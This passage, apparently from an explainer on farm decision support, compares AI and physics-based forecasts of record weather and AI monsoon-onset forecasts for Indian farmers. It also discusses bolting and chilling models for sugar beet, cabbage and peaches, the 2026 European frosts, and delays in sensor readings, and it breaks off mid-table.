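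Part of HRES's advantage over AI models on record-breaking weather comes from how the forecasts were scored. Following the usual convention, Zhang and colleagues scored the main AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. In forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models predicted heat and cold records better than HRES when judged against ERA5, but HRES did best when judged against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models with either reference.

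One of Zhang and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on operational analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. HRES still predicted the records better when they scored both models against those analyses.

### Newer models that give probabilities

A probabilistic forecast consists of many runs, called an ensemble, and the forecast chance of a record is the share of runs that break it. In the earlier orchard example, protection was worth its cost when the chance of damaging frost was above 5%. In an ensemble of 64 runs, that means at least 4 must show one. The average of all 64 could still be well above freezing.

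Wessel and colleagues tested two such AI models from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs, both raw and after a statistical correction fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts. The records again came from 1979–2017.

Their main measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The table shows the improvement three days ahead and, across all lead times, the share of records that were hotter than every run.

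| Forecast | Brier score improvement over raw physics ensemble | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction reduced the misses as much as the AI models did, but partly because the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, about 39% more than occurred. WeatherNext 2 predicted a number within about 3% of the actual total.

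On 19 July 2022, London set a temperature record that was higher than any run of the raw physics ensemble had forecast 36 or 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the record.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, with a Brier score advantage of 7–10% three days ahead and 16–19% three and a half days ahead, when most stations would have been in daytime. Even so, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every AI run, while 62–63% were hotter than every run of the physics ensemble. A farm is more like a weather station than the average of a grid cell tens of kilometres wide, so the station figures are probably the better guide to what a grower would experience.

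The results here also depend on the reference dataset. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. When the forecasts were judged against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The station results are therefore important support for the claim in the preprint's title.

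### Better scores from fewer false alarms

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles' forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. They used records from 1979–2021 as thresholds, then set more extreme thresholds in steps of the normal year-to-year variation in each month's extreme. Their main score measures errors only in the part of the forecast beyond the record. It also includes days when no record fell, so false alarms count against a model.

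Two days ahead, the AI models did better than the physics ensemble on this score, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the models also did better on wind two days ahead, but GenCast-mini, a small version of WeatherGen's design, did 29% worse.

For heat at least two standard deviations beyond the record, the AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble in two-day forecasts rose to 55–62%. This is weak evidence against a cap on the AI forecasts, because only 28 grid-cell readings in the year were that extreme. The physics ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mostly by avoiding false alarms.

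False alarms also explain most of WeatherNext 2's result for ordinary heat records, since about 99% of its improvement came from occasions when no record fell. When a record did fall, its full forecasts were 3% worse than the physics ensemble's, and they were 18% worse for the 28 most extreme readings.

Fewer false alarms save money, but growers who lose far more from a missed event than from unnecessary protection should care more about record-breaking days. The evidence is better for cold. When temperatures fell at least two standard deviations below the old record, WeatherNext 2's average error beyond that threshold was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 against 0.74 degrees). This could help fruit growers if it holds for spring nights, although record cold and damaging frost aren't the same thing.

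The preprints show that AI weather models do not always fail when the weather passes a local record. For temperature, they also cast doubt on the ranking in Zhang and colleagues' study. But the main tests of the newer models cover only 2022, both preprints rely partly on WeatherNext 2, and neither tests rainfall. The older models still forecast temperatures that are too low on record-hot days, whether the cause is averaging or poor extrapolation, and a farm app that displays those forecasts unadjusted would have the same error.

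### New to the place or new to the model

A local record may also be a weak test of extrapolation. London's 2022 heat was unprecedented there, but a model trained on global data has hotter afternoons from Spain in its training set. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather systems had brought extreme rain to other regions. They also cite an experiment in which the AI model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such storms. Both results fit the idea that a weather model can apply patterns learned from other places, as a yield model can, but the Dubai result covers only one event.

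*Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of cases from 2020 to 2024: heatwaves, freezes, severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that often bring heavy rain). It compares temperature forecasts with weather station measurements where possible. For several hazards, it also includes less extreme days to identify models that predict disasters too often.

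McGovern and colleagues found mixed results for single-forecast AI models. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, ECMWF's AI model AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, while GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did not. None of the three beat HRES on night-time temperatures. In major freezes, all the models had trouble predicting the lowest temperatures well in advance. The researchers suggest that the forecasts may have been too warm, an error that could leave a grower without a frost warning. The AI models outlined areas at risk of severe storms better than HRES did, but they predicted too much risk on less extreme days.

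### India's monsoon messages

None of these systematic comparisons scored the amount of rain, which matters most to farmers without irrigation. Only about 55% of India's sown area has access to irrigation, according to Mint's *IMD to forecast monsoon arrival at block level to help farmers plan*. On the rest, farmers have to judge when the monsoon has really begun. If they sow after an early burst of rain and a dry spell follows, the seedlings may die.

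In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's start to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Sakshi Post's *AI-based weather forecasting*. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025) describes how the non-profit designed the messages and tested them with farmers.

In the forecasts, the monsoon's start, or onset, was the first five-day wet spell that brought at least as much rain as such a spell typically brings locally, provided that no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. Rain before the monsoon reached Kerala, in the far south, didn't count, because farmers in focus groups generally didn't regard it as monsoon rain.

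To choose the weather models, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues tested six AI models and one physics-based model on past monsoons, using a simpler definition of onset (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). Most of the AI models had trained on data up to about 2018, which left six later seasons for testing, each with only one onset. The researchers therefore also ran the publicly available models on 1965–1978, before the training data began. They started forecasts twice a week from May onwards so that they could also detect false alarms.

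Up to 15 days ahead, most models' predictions of the onset in central India were about two days more accurate than the average historical date. Beyond that, most did no better than the average date, and their probabilities were generally too confident. Masiwal and colleagues chose AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physical equations with a neural network. They rejected FuXi partly because it sometimes predicted no onset all summer.

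Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, then combined the two AI models with a statistical model of what a farmer could already work out. By late June, a farmer whose fields are still dry knows that the monsoon hasn't started, so the average date is no longer a sensible expectation. The statistical model uses 124 years of rain-gauge records and the rule

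chance of onset next week = share of past onsets in that week ÷ share of past onsets still to come

In an area around 18°N, 9% of past rainy-season onsets fell in the week after 26 June. If the rains hadn't started by then, the chance that they would start that week was 42%, which implies that about 21% of past onsets came after 26 June (0.09 ÷ 0.42). Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecast shouldn't be issued unless it beats this model based on past onsets, and the AI models alone didn't beat it more than a week ahead.

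The combined forecast uses logistic regression, like the model of French wheat losses, but with five outcomes: onset in each of the next four weeks, or later. Its inputs are the statistical model's probabilities and each AI model's predictions of the wettest five days and driest ten days. Because the AI models can't forecast rain far enough ahead to rule out a dry spell in the month after onset, the regression gives a predicted wet spell less weight at times of year when drought has often followed early rain.

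The regression's published formula has about 150 coefficients. They were fitted to 25 monsoon seasons in 32 grid cells that often have the same weather, so the regression could easily fit chance patterns. Aitken and colleagues tested it on 2000–2024, leaving out one season at a time. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 15% better than the statistical model's, and it kept some advantage up to four weeks ahead. AIFS had trained on most of those seasons, so this test may overstate the forecast's skill. On 1965–1978, which neither AI model had trained on, the gains were smaller and lasted up to three weeks ahead.

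### The 2025 and 2026 monsoons

The 2025 monsoon reached Kerala on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled from 29 May for more than two weeks. Masiwal and colleagues show that AIFS and NeuralGCM, started on 20 May, both predicted heavy rain in the south followed by almost three dry weeks across much of central India. A farmer who relied on the early arrival in Kerala could have sown too soon.

The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than that of the historical distribution of onset dates, compared with 5–10% better in 2000–2024. The margin grew because the historical distribution did worse, while the forecast was about as accurate as in a typical year. Staying accurate in such an unusual season is still a good result, but one season is little more than a single test, and the forecast's developers did the scoring.

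In seven grid cells, the rains, as defined for farming, had begun before the first forecast went out, and in another five, one forecast went out one to three days after onset. Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of the score because they weren't failures of the model, but for farmers they were still failures of the service.

The programme also avoided areas where dry spells often followed the first rains, and areas where onset dates varied widely within a grid cell. It was sensible to withhold forecasts that might mislead, but farmers in some of the places with the highest risk of a false start got none, and the published accuracy doesn't apply to those places.

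In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own system, which combines AI with physics-based models. Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026) reports that the system gives weekly forecasts for 3,196 blocks, or sub-districts, up to four weeks ahead, with a stated error of four days.

The following season was also unusual. On 15 May, the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). It arrived about nine days after that date, five days outside the department's margin of error, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). Erratic rain in June then left small farmers less time to sow.

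The Kerala forecast is separate from the block forecasts, and Aitken and colleagues note that the onset date in Kerala correlates little with onset in the rest of India. The missed Kerala forecast is therefore not evidence against the new system. A proper test would compare the system's weekly probabilities with local rain gauge readings and report results separately for blocks where the rains came unusually late.

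## Crop timing models and premature bolting

A temperature of −3°C can kill an open peach flower but leave a closed bud unharmed. Heat, drought and heavy rain also do more damage at some stages of growth than at others. To warn farmers of damage, a decision-support system therefore needs a model of the crop's phenology as well as an accurate weather forecast. Phenology models can be wrong in mild weather too, and their errors are then easy to miss because the season doesn't look extreme.

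### Adding up warmth

Most phenology models add up growing degree-days. Suppose a variety flowers after 700 degree-days above 8°C. At a steady 18°C it gains 10 degree-days a day and flowers after 70 days, while at 20°C it gains 12 and flowers after 58 days. Mohammadian, Rezaei and Yosefabadi used this method to time the growth of autumn-sown sugar beet. The plants had four to six leaves after 300–400 degree-days and 14 to 16 leaves after 700–750. Cold killed hardly any plants at the later stage.

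The simple degree-day formula assumes that each extra degree speeds up development by the same amount, but crops stop speeding up when it gets hot enough. On a day that ranges from 22 to 38°C, the mean is 30°C, and the formula gives 22 degree-days above a base of 8°C. If the crop gains nothing from warmth above 30°C, a common correction replaces the maximum with 30°C, which lowers the mean to 26°C and gives only 18 degree-days. After ten such days, the simple formula overcounts by 40 degree-days. The two formulas would give nearly the same total over a record with few days above 30°C.

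Flowering causes a worse problem, because many crops need cold before they can flower. In a degree-day model, warmth always speeds development, so a cold spring delays every stage. But in the field, that cold may be prompting beets to flower a year early.

### Cold, day length and warmth

In its first year, sugar beet normally grows leaves and the root that farmers harvest, and in its second it flowers. *Influence of external factors on growth and development of sugar-beet* (Smit, 1983) reports that a long cold period vernalizes the plant, which then needs long days and somewhat higher temperatures before the growing point starts to form a flowering stem. Winter normally supplies the cold, but if a young crop gets enough of it in spring, some plants bolt in their first summer.

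Cold seems to act mostly on the growing point. In a 1934 experiment that Smit recounts, Chroboczek wound rubber tubing around the crowns of beetroots, just below the leaf stalks, and ran cold water through it. All the treated plants flowered, while untreated plants didn't. When he cooled the lower part of the root instead, only 10% flowered.

Even a fairly short hot period after the cold can weaken or cancel vernalization, an effect called devernalization. Seed producers can make use of this. *Sugar-beet seed advancement to increase establishment and decrease bolting* (Durrant and Jaggard, 2009) reports seed treatments that both sped up emergence and reduced bolting. The temperature and length of the treatment mattered more for preventing bolting than for helping the seedlings establish.

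Other crops respond differently. Japanese growers sow spring cabbage in autumn and harvest it in spring. The plant forms flower buds after chilling, but only once it has reached a certain size. Long, warm days then make the stem grow. Lettuce bolts mainly in heat and long days.

| Crop | What leads to premature bolting | Effect of a warm spring |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar beet | Cold after sowing, then long days | Lowers the risk |
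| Spring cabbage | Chilling of a large enough plant, then warm, long days | Raises the risk once flower buds have formed |
| Lettuce | Heat and long days | Raises the risk |

A system that applied one temperature rule to all three crops would get the direction of the effect wrong for at least one of them, because a cold spring raises the risk of bolting in beet but may delay it in lettuce.

### Two ways to count cold in sugar beet

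British sugar-beet growers want to sow early because a longer season gives a bigger crop, but early sowing exposes the plants to more cold. An older method of estimating the risk of bolting, the cool-day model, counts the days after sowing when the maximum temperature is below 12°C. It counts a day that peaks at 11°C the same as one that peaks at 1°C, and it doesn't count a cold night if the following afternoon is warm.

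Milford, Jarvis and Walters developed a replacement in *A vernalization-intensity model to predict bolting in sugar beet* (2009). It adds up the hours between 0 and 13°C from sowing to the end of June, giving more weight to temperatures that vernalize the plants more strongly. Each variety has a vernalization requirement, which is the number of weighted hours it can take before it starts to bolt, and a bolting sensitivity, which is how fast bolting increases after that. Above the requirement,

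bolters per hectare = bolting sensitivity × (vernalizing hours − vernalization requirement)

and below it the model predicts none. Henly, in *Reining in those bolters in beet*, an article for farmers, reports a requirement of around 140 hours for most varieties. These must be weighted hours, because March alone has 744 hours and most of them fall within the model's temperature range in England. Each hour above the requirement adds about 400 bolters per hectare in resistant varieties and up to five times as many in susceptible ones.

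The following example uses those published figures and invented totals of vernalizing hours. A typical crop has about 100,000 plants per hectare, so 1,000 bolters per hectare are 1% of the crop.

| Sowing date and spring | Vernalizing hours | Bolters per hectare, resistant variety | Bolters per hectare, susceptible variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March, ordinary | 150 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 March, ordinary | 120 | 0 | 0 |
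| 5 March, cold | 175 | 14,000 | 70,000 |
| 25 March, cold | 145 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The cold spring adds 25 hours to both sowings. In the resistant variety, this produces 10,000 more bolters in the early crop but only 2,000 more in the late one, because most of the extra hours only bring the late crop up to its requirement. At 200 hours, the formula would give the susceptible variety more bolters than plants, so it must be wrong for the very coldest springs.

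Milford and colleagues used variety trials from 1973 to 2006 and deliberately early sowings from 2000 to 2008. They fitted the model to one part of the variety-trial data and tested it on another, where it separated high-risk from low-risk crops better than the cool-day model did. If both parts included trials from the same spring, this was a better test of the model at new sites than in new springs. They also used the model to interpret the many bolters in 2008, but this wasn't an independent test because the early-sown trials used to build the model ran through that year.

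Growth-chamber experiments separately supported the model. In *Development of new quantitative physiological and molecular breeding parameters*, Chiurugwi, Holmes and colleagues (2013) gave seven varieties controlled amounts of cold and counted how many plants bolted. In a chamber, researchers can vary the cold while keeping day length and later warmth constant, which they can't do in the field. The results confirmed that varieties have a requirement and a sensitivity, and let the researchers refine the model.

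They concluded that breeders have more to gain from raising the requirement than from lowering the sensitivity. In the example above, raising the resistant variety's requirement by 20 hours would remove all the bolters from the early crop in the ordinary spring and leave 6,000 in the cold one. Halving its sensitivity would leave 2,000 in the ordinary spring and 7,000 in the cold one. But above 180 vernalizing hours, halving the sensitivity would leave fewer bolters than raising the requirement, so the safer choice depends on how cold a spring the breeder is preparing for.

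### Three mild years in a row

Growers normally see a variety's score on a recommended list, rather than its requirement or sensitivity. According to Farmers Weekly's *Bolting model aims to improve decision-making*, that score was the average number of bolters in the previous three years of trials. Colin Walters of British Sugar, one of the model's developers, pointed out that those years might have been mild. If they were, a grower could choose an apparently resistant variety, sow it early and find far more bolters than expected from its score.

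Suppose the susceptible variety above went through three trial years with 135, 138 and 142 vernalizing hours. It would produce no bolters in the first two years and 4,000 per hectare in the third, so its score would be about 1,300, or 1.3% of the crop. The resistant variety would score about 270. Both scores look small, and a grower could not use either to predict bolting in the cold spring with 175 hours, when 70% of the susceptible variety's plants would bolt.

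Three-year periods without a bad spring are common. Henly reports severe bolting in two of the previous ten years. If such years occur at random with that frequency, the chance of none in three consecutive years is 0.8³, or 51%.

In the cold spring of 2008, even the most resistant varieties typically bolted in frost-prone fields if growers had sown them before mid-March. Their scores were correct averages of the trial results, but the 2008 crop grew in different conditions. Because of the threshold, the small numbers of bolters in mild years are a poor guide to how many plants will bolt in a cold year.

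The British list still used three-year averages in 2021 (Barratt, 2021, *Physiology Focus*). It gave separate figures for normal sowings and for trials sown from the last week of February to about 5 March, and it put a red cross beside varieties unsuitable for sowing before mid-March. Sowing trials early exposes varieties to more cold than an ordinary crop gets, but in a mild spring the early trials get less cold too. *Early-sown bolting trials to characterise varietal bolting*, a project summary from the British Beet Research Organisation (BBRO), states that even these trials weren't cold enough to estimate the model's two parameters for each variety.

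Breeders have also sown beet about 500 km north of its growing area, which Smit reports exposed bolting-prone plants even better than early sowing did. This method also borrows seasons from a different region, but day length changes with latitude, so the northern plants don't experience exactly the conditions of a cold spring in the beet-growing area.

### Why the better model proved too complex

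To be useful during the season, the vernalization-intensity model needed current temperatures from near each field. BBRO wanted a network of cheap recorders run by British Sugar's area managers, with somebody to collect the readings centrally, update the vernalizing hours and send warnings. It also wanted regular trials of new varieties, because parameters for a variety that farmers no longer sow are of little use. Both Henly and Farmers Weekly described the service as about to start.

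The spring of 2013 was also cold. Air temperatures averaged 6°C below normal from 20 March to 8 April, when growers sowed many of the crops that later emerged badly, according to Farmers Weekly's *Cold weather ‘triggered sugar beet problems’* (2013). BBRO afterwards commissioned a review of the bolting models. BBRO's *How do you know when to drill?* (2019) explains that the weighting of temperatures and the statistical procedure for finding each threshold had proved too complex in practice.

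The reviewers combined bolter counts from all the main variety trials since 1972 and all the early-sown trials since 2000 with records from nearby weather stations. They searched for the temperature range and period that best explained the number of bolters, and settled on the number of hours below 7°C between sowing and the end of June, which anyone with a logging thermometer can compute.

The simpler rule of counting hours below 7°C is convenient, but it relies more on a correlation than on how the plant responds to temperature. Barratt gives the vernalizing range as 3–12°C, with the strongest effect in the middle. Ten days at a steady 9°C would therefore contain 240 vernalizing hours, but the rule would count none of them. Ten days at 14°C with ten hours of frost each night would add 100 hours, even though the temperature would hardly ever be in the vernalizing range. The rule can work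 well because most British springs with many hours below 7°C probably also have many between 7 and 12°C. In a spring without that pattern, its risk estimate could be wrong even if no single temperature was unusual.

The hourly count did help in early 2019, when days were unseasonably warm. A rule based on daily maximum temperatures would probably have treated many of those days as safe. BBRO found from the hourly temperatures that cold hours had been accumulating quickly. With cooler weather on the way, it expected more than half of a 192-hour period to be risk hours and advised growers to wait a little longer. It stressed that the advice didn't come from any one of the models.

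### Do young plants feel the cold?

The British models start counting at sowing because a seed can respond to cold as soon as it takes up water. Some experiments cast doubt on this. Chroboczek found that the younger the plants were when a cold treatment began, the fewer of them flowered, which suggests a juvenile stage when cold has little effect. But he also considered that young plants might respond to cold normally and then lose the effect more easily in later warmth.

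Later experiments didn't settle the question. Smit describes one in which no plants flowered after cold treatment at the seedling stage, but the researcher then kept them at 18–22°C, which may have devernalized them. Heide found that beetroots of any age responded to cold, although older ones responded somewhat more. Two other researchers vernalized sugar-beet seed.

In most springs, forecasts are similar whether young plants can't respond to cold or respond but easily lose the effect, because a warm spell usually follows the early cold. The difference matters in a spring that stays cold. If young plants can't respond, the cold hours just after sowing are harmless, and a model that counts them will predict too many bolters. If they can respond, those hours count in full because no warm spell cancels them. A bolting model fitted to ordinary springs could assume the wrong explanation without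 anyone noticing.

Mohammadian and colleagues found that plant age affected bolting in autumn-sown beet more than the number of days with vernalizing temperatures did. Larger plants survived the winter better but were more likely to bolt, so they recommended accepting more frost losses among plants with only four to six leaves. A model that counts only cold hours would not capture this trade-off.

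### Spring cabbage

In *An Empirical Method for Diagnosing Premature Bolting Risk in Spring Cabbage*, Takada, Okada and Toyota (2021) describe a model that relies heavily on the plant's age and size. They found that Kinkei-201 plants had a high risk of bolting if they had fewer than 6.5 head leaves weighing over 1 gram when the growing point began to form flower buds. The model therefore has to predict both when the buds form and how many leaves the plant has by then.

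In its first part, the model gives each day a development rate based on mean temperature, then adds up the rates from 0 at sowing to 1 when buds form. For the 2010–2014 seasons, the predicted dates had a root-mean-square error of 5.3 days. That figure excludes outliers, so it may leave out the cases where the crop developed most unusually.

The second part estimates the number of head leaves as

head leaves = 0.0248 × accumulated daily temperature − c

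where c ranged from 24.485 to 28.613 depending on the year. The difference looks small but isn't. At an accumulated temperature of 1,300, the formula gives 7.8 leaves with the lowest value of c and 3.6 with the highest, so the same crop would be either safe or at high risk. If the mean temperature is 8°C, a date error of 5.3 days changes the estimate by only about one leaf. Most of the uncertainty in this example therefore comes from c, which a grower can't know at sowing.

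A grower could estimate c during the season by cutting open a few heads and weighing the leaves. For example, a count of 5 leaves at an accumulated temperature of 1,250 would give c = 31 − 5 = 26, which the grower could then use in the formula for the remaining weeks. The method was developed on one variety, so the limit of 6.5 leaves would also need checking before anyone used it on another.

### What a missed forecast costs

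Whether early sowing of sugar beet is worth the risk depends on how much harm bolters do, and published figures differ widely. Smit cites an estimate that yield falls by 1% for every 4% of plants that bolt. Henly gives a loss of 1 tonne per hectare for every 1% of bolters left in the field, which is about 1.4% of a 70-tonne crop. BBRO's *Advisory Bulletin No 8* (2026) warns that one bolter or weed beet per square metre can reduce yield by 11%. One bolter per square metre is 10% of plants at normal density, which implies a loss of about 1.1% for each 1% of bolters.

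In the cold-spring example, 14% of the early-sown resistant crop bolted. The estimated yield loss is 3.5% by the first figure, 20% by the second and about 15% by the third. Henly puts the gain from early sowing at 5–10%, so the grower would be better off that year only if the first figure is right. Over ten years, however, even a 20% loss in two of them averages 4% a year, which is less than the typical gain.

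But this calculation leaves out the seeds. A bolter can shed about 1,500 of them, and they can survive in the soil for more than ten years, so one unpulled bolter per square metre could leave 15 million seeds per hectare. The weed beet that grow from them compete with later beet crops and attract pests. A grower can prevent this by removing the bolters before they set seed, but there may be too many to pull by hand. Henly gives a cost of up to £50 per hectare for cutting them or wiping them with herbicide. A yield model scored on this year's harvest would miss most of the removal cost and the harm to later crops.

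### Trees that bloom before the last frost

Fruit trees need cold for a different reason. A peach tree goes dormant in autumn and needs a period of chilling before warmth can make it bloom. In a mild winter, the chilling may take longer, but the buds develop faster once it is complete. The tree can then bloom several weeks early, when cold nights are still possible.

The oldest of the common chilling models counts hours between 0 and 7.2°C, almost the same measure as BBRO's rule for beet. The Utah model, developed for peaches, adds a full unit for each hour between about 2.5 and 9°C, adds partial units just outside that range, and subtracts units for hours above 16°C. A third, the Dynamic Model, treats chilling as a two-step process in which heat can destroy the product of the first step but not of the second.

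| Temperature over one day | Chilling hours | Utah units |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 5°C | 24 | 24 |
| 12 hours at 3°C, 12 at 6°C | 24 | 24 |
| Steady 9°C | 0 | 24 |
| 12 hours at 5°C, 12 at 17°C | 12 | 6 |

If past winters mostly had days like the first two, the two models would fit the record equally well, and no amount of that data could show which was right. Their predictions differ when a winter has long spells at 9°C or afternoons at 17°C.

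Chilling models can even disagree about whether a warm winter will make a tree bloom early or late. Suppose a tree normally completes its chilling on 1 February and then needs 150 degree-days above 5°C to bloom. At a mean of 8°C it gains 3 degree-days a day and blooms 50 days later, on 23 March. In a warm winter with a mean of 10°C it gains 5 a day and needs only 30 days. A model that predicts the tree will complete its chilling on 11 February therefore predicts bloom on 13 March, ten days early, while a model that predicts it will do so on 3 March predicts bloom on 2 April, ten days late.

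Now suppose the forecast for 20 March is −3°C. KGZS, Slovenia's chamber of agriculture and forestry, gives growers a table of temperatures that can damage fruit trees:

| Stage | Damaging temperature |
|---|---|
| Buds before the petals show fully | −7 to −4°C |
| Pink or white buds, just before bloom | −4 to −2°C |
| Full bloom | −2°C |
| Petals falling | 0°C |

If the first model is right, the flowers will be open when the temperature falls to −3°C and the grower should protect them, but if the second is right, the buds are probably still closed enough to survive. An app that has the wrong growth stage can therefore give the wrong advice even with a perfect temperature forecast. The damage thresholds are also approximate. KGZS warns that anything below −1°C could in theory damage open flowers, and that the harm depends on species, variety and how long the cold lasts.

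### The frosts of spring 2026

On 25 March 2026, KGZS warned Slovenian growers of approaching cold and possible snow in the lowlands. *Upoštevajte te nasvete, da rastline zaščitite pred pozebo* (2026) reported that peaches and apricots were already in bloom. Even a brief drop below −2°C could damage the flowers, according to Slovenske novice's *Prihaja mraz, ki lahko uniči pridelek*. Slovenske novice (2026) later reported that early warmth had brought plants out of dormancy before a frost that it dated to May. It described extensive damage to orchards and vineyards, especially in low and sheltered places where cold air collects.

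However, Reporter's *Pridelava breskev v Vipavski dolini izumira?* stated on 28 July that peaches in the Vipava Valley had borne well and that the frost had caused trouble for only some growers. A system that predicted total loss from early bloom dates and regional temperatures would therefore have been wrong for much of the valley.

The best damage figures for Slovenia come from the year before. In lowland areas, temperatures mostly fell below −5°C between 18 and 20 March 2025, according to KGZS's *Pobuda za začetek ocenjevanja škode zaradi pozebe 2025* (2025). Gorenjski glas' *Nadomestilo za škodo po pozebi* (2026) puts the damage from the 2025 frost at about €25 million for 345 apple growers with 1,512 hectares, or roughly €16,500 per hectare. The government set aside €2.8 million for them, about 11% of the loss.

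Czech growers had a much worse spring in 2026. Frost came in two waves, around 10 April and at the end of the month. During the second, temperatures in many places fell to between −3 and −6°C for six to eight hours, as iDNES.cz's *Mrazy zničily téměř polovinu české úrody ovoce. Ovocnáři čekají na kompenzace* reports. The expected apple harvest was 47% below the five-year average, and the expected peach harvest was 67% below. By September, growers expected about 64,000 tonnes of fruit instead of the usual 140,000, and nearly half the country's commercial orchard area had damage above 80%, according to e15's *Jarní mrazy zničily českým ovocnářům úrodu za 1,3 miliardy. Nejhůř dopadla jablka*.

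These losses alone don't show that the trees bloomed early, because a late frost can also damage blossom that opens on schedule. Telling the two apart requires both bloom dates and damage figures. If the predicted bloom date was wrong, the phenology model needs work, but if only the cold was unusual, a better weather forecast or more frost protection would help more.

A single threshold for apples would also have misled some Czech growers. Gala and related varieties often survived, while varieties related to Jonagold suffered badly. Plovdiv24.bg's *Производител* describes cherry trees in the Bulgarian district of Kyustendil that survived on one side of a road while those a few metres away on the other side lost everything. Local air currents may explain the difference. A phenology model that used one temperature for both sides would predict the same bloom stage and frost risk for each.

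### What growers can see for themselves

A good model can warn beet growers of bolting before it is visible. Smit notes that a plant shows no outward change at the end of its chilling, and Dutch bolters appear from early July onwards. Henly expected the British model to give growers about six weeks' notice, enough to arrange for workers to remove the bolters.

Growers can judge early on whether their field is colder than the weather station. Barratt lists distance from the sea, shelter from woods or buildings and the direction of the slope among the factors that affect this, and suggests checking soil temperature at seed depth. In March 2026, warmer days had made an early start possible on some farms, but BBRO's *Advisory Bulletin* (2026) still advised against sowing bolting-prone varieties early because cold spells might return. By July, BBRO was reporting bolters in some fields and telling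 growers to pull them out by hand.

Fruit growers can usually learn more by looking at their trees than from a model. They can see whether the buds are closed, pink or open, and which varieties are furthest ahead. After a frost, blackened fruitlets show some of the damage, but not all of it is visible at once. When KGZS surveyed the Pomurje region in April 2021, it found 80–100% damage to stone fruit, most of which had black fruitlets, but warned that the full extent would be clear only once the weather warmed up (KGZS, 2021).

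Before a frost, knowing the crop's observed growth stage helps more than trying again to choose between chilling models. In the invented peach orchard, a grower who saw open flowers on 13 March could enter that date in the app to replace the predicted flowering date of 2 April. The forecast of −3°C for 20 March would then trigger a warning, giving the grower a week to prepare.

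## Late and misleading sensor readings

A grower who has checked that the peaches are in flower still needs to know how cold they are, but an app always shows the temperature from some earlier moment. Sensor lag is the delay between a change in the field and a usable reading in the system. It ranges from seconds for a good thermometer to weeks for some satellite products.

### Where the delay comes from

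A thermometer needs time to reach the temperature of the air around it. The usual description is a first-order response, in which the reading changes faster the further it is from the air temperature:

rate of change of reading = (air temperature − reading) ÷ time constant

After a sudden change in air temperature, a thermometer's reading covers 63% of the gap between the old and new temperatures in one time constant and 95% in three. Burt (2025), in *Improved time constant of a newly released air temperature sensor*, measured a time constant of 10.7 seconds in air moving at 1 metre per second and 17.1 seconds at 0.2 metres per second.

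Most of a station's delay comes from the louvred screen that shelters the thermometer from sun and rain, because the screen also slows the air. Harrison and Burt (2021), in *Quantifying uncertainties in climate data*, compared a thermometer in a standard screen at Reading, England, with one in a fan-ventilated housing beside it. The time constant in the screen was about 3 minutes at a wind speed of 1 metre per second and at least 15 minutes in calm air. A tensiometer, which measures how tightly soil holds water, can be slower still and may take up to several hours to respond, according to *Dual-Frequency Soil Moisture Meter Method for Simultaneous Estimation of Soil Moisture*.

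The reading then takes time to reach the grower. If a station logs the temperature every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to deliver each reading, the figure in the app is 15 minutes old when it arrives and 45 minutes old just before the next one replaces it.

Satellite data have longer delays, partly because of cloud. *Examining Rapid Onset Drought Development Using the Thermal Infrared–Based Evaporative Stress Index* (Otkin, Anderson and colleagues, 2013) describes a drought index that needs cloudless mornings. Its satellites observe the United States continuously, but only 75% of the country gets a new value at least once a week, and 95% at least once every 20 days. To fill the gaps, the researchers average the clear days over two, four or eight weeks. If a crop's stress rises steadily, a four-week average equals its stress two weeks ago, so averaging adds a delay of about half the averaging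 period.

Satellite vegetation indices also detect drought late because they measure the greenness of plants. Otkin and colleagues note that the drought signal becomes strong only after the plants have suffered significant damage.

### A frost night

When the air cools at a steady rate, the thermometer's error settles at the cooling rate multiplied by the time constant. If the air cools by 2°C an hour and the time constant is 10 minutes, the thermometer reads 2 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.3°C too warm. If logging and transmission take another 45 minutes, they add 2 × 45 ÷ 60 = 1.5°C to the error. The table shows such a night, in °C.

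| Time | Air | Thermometer | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
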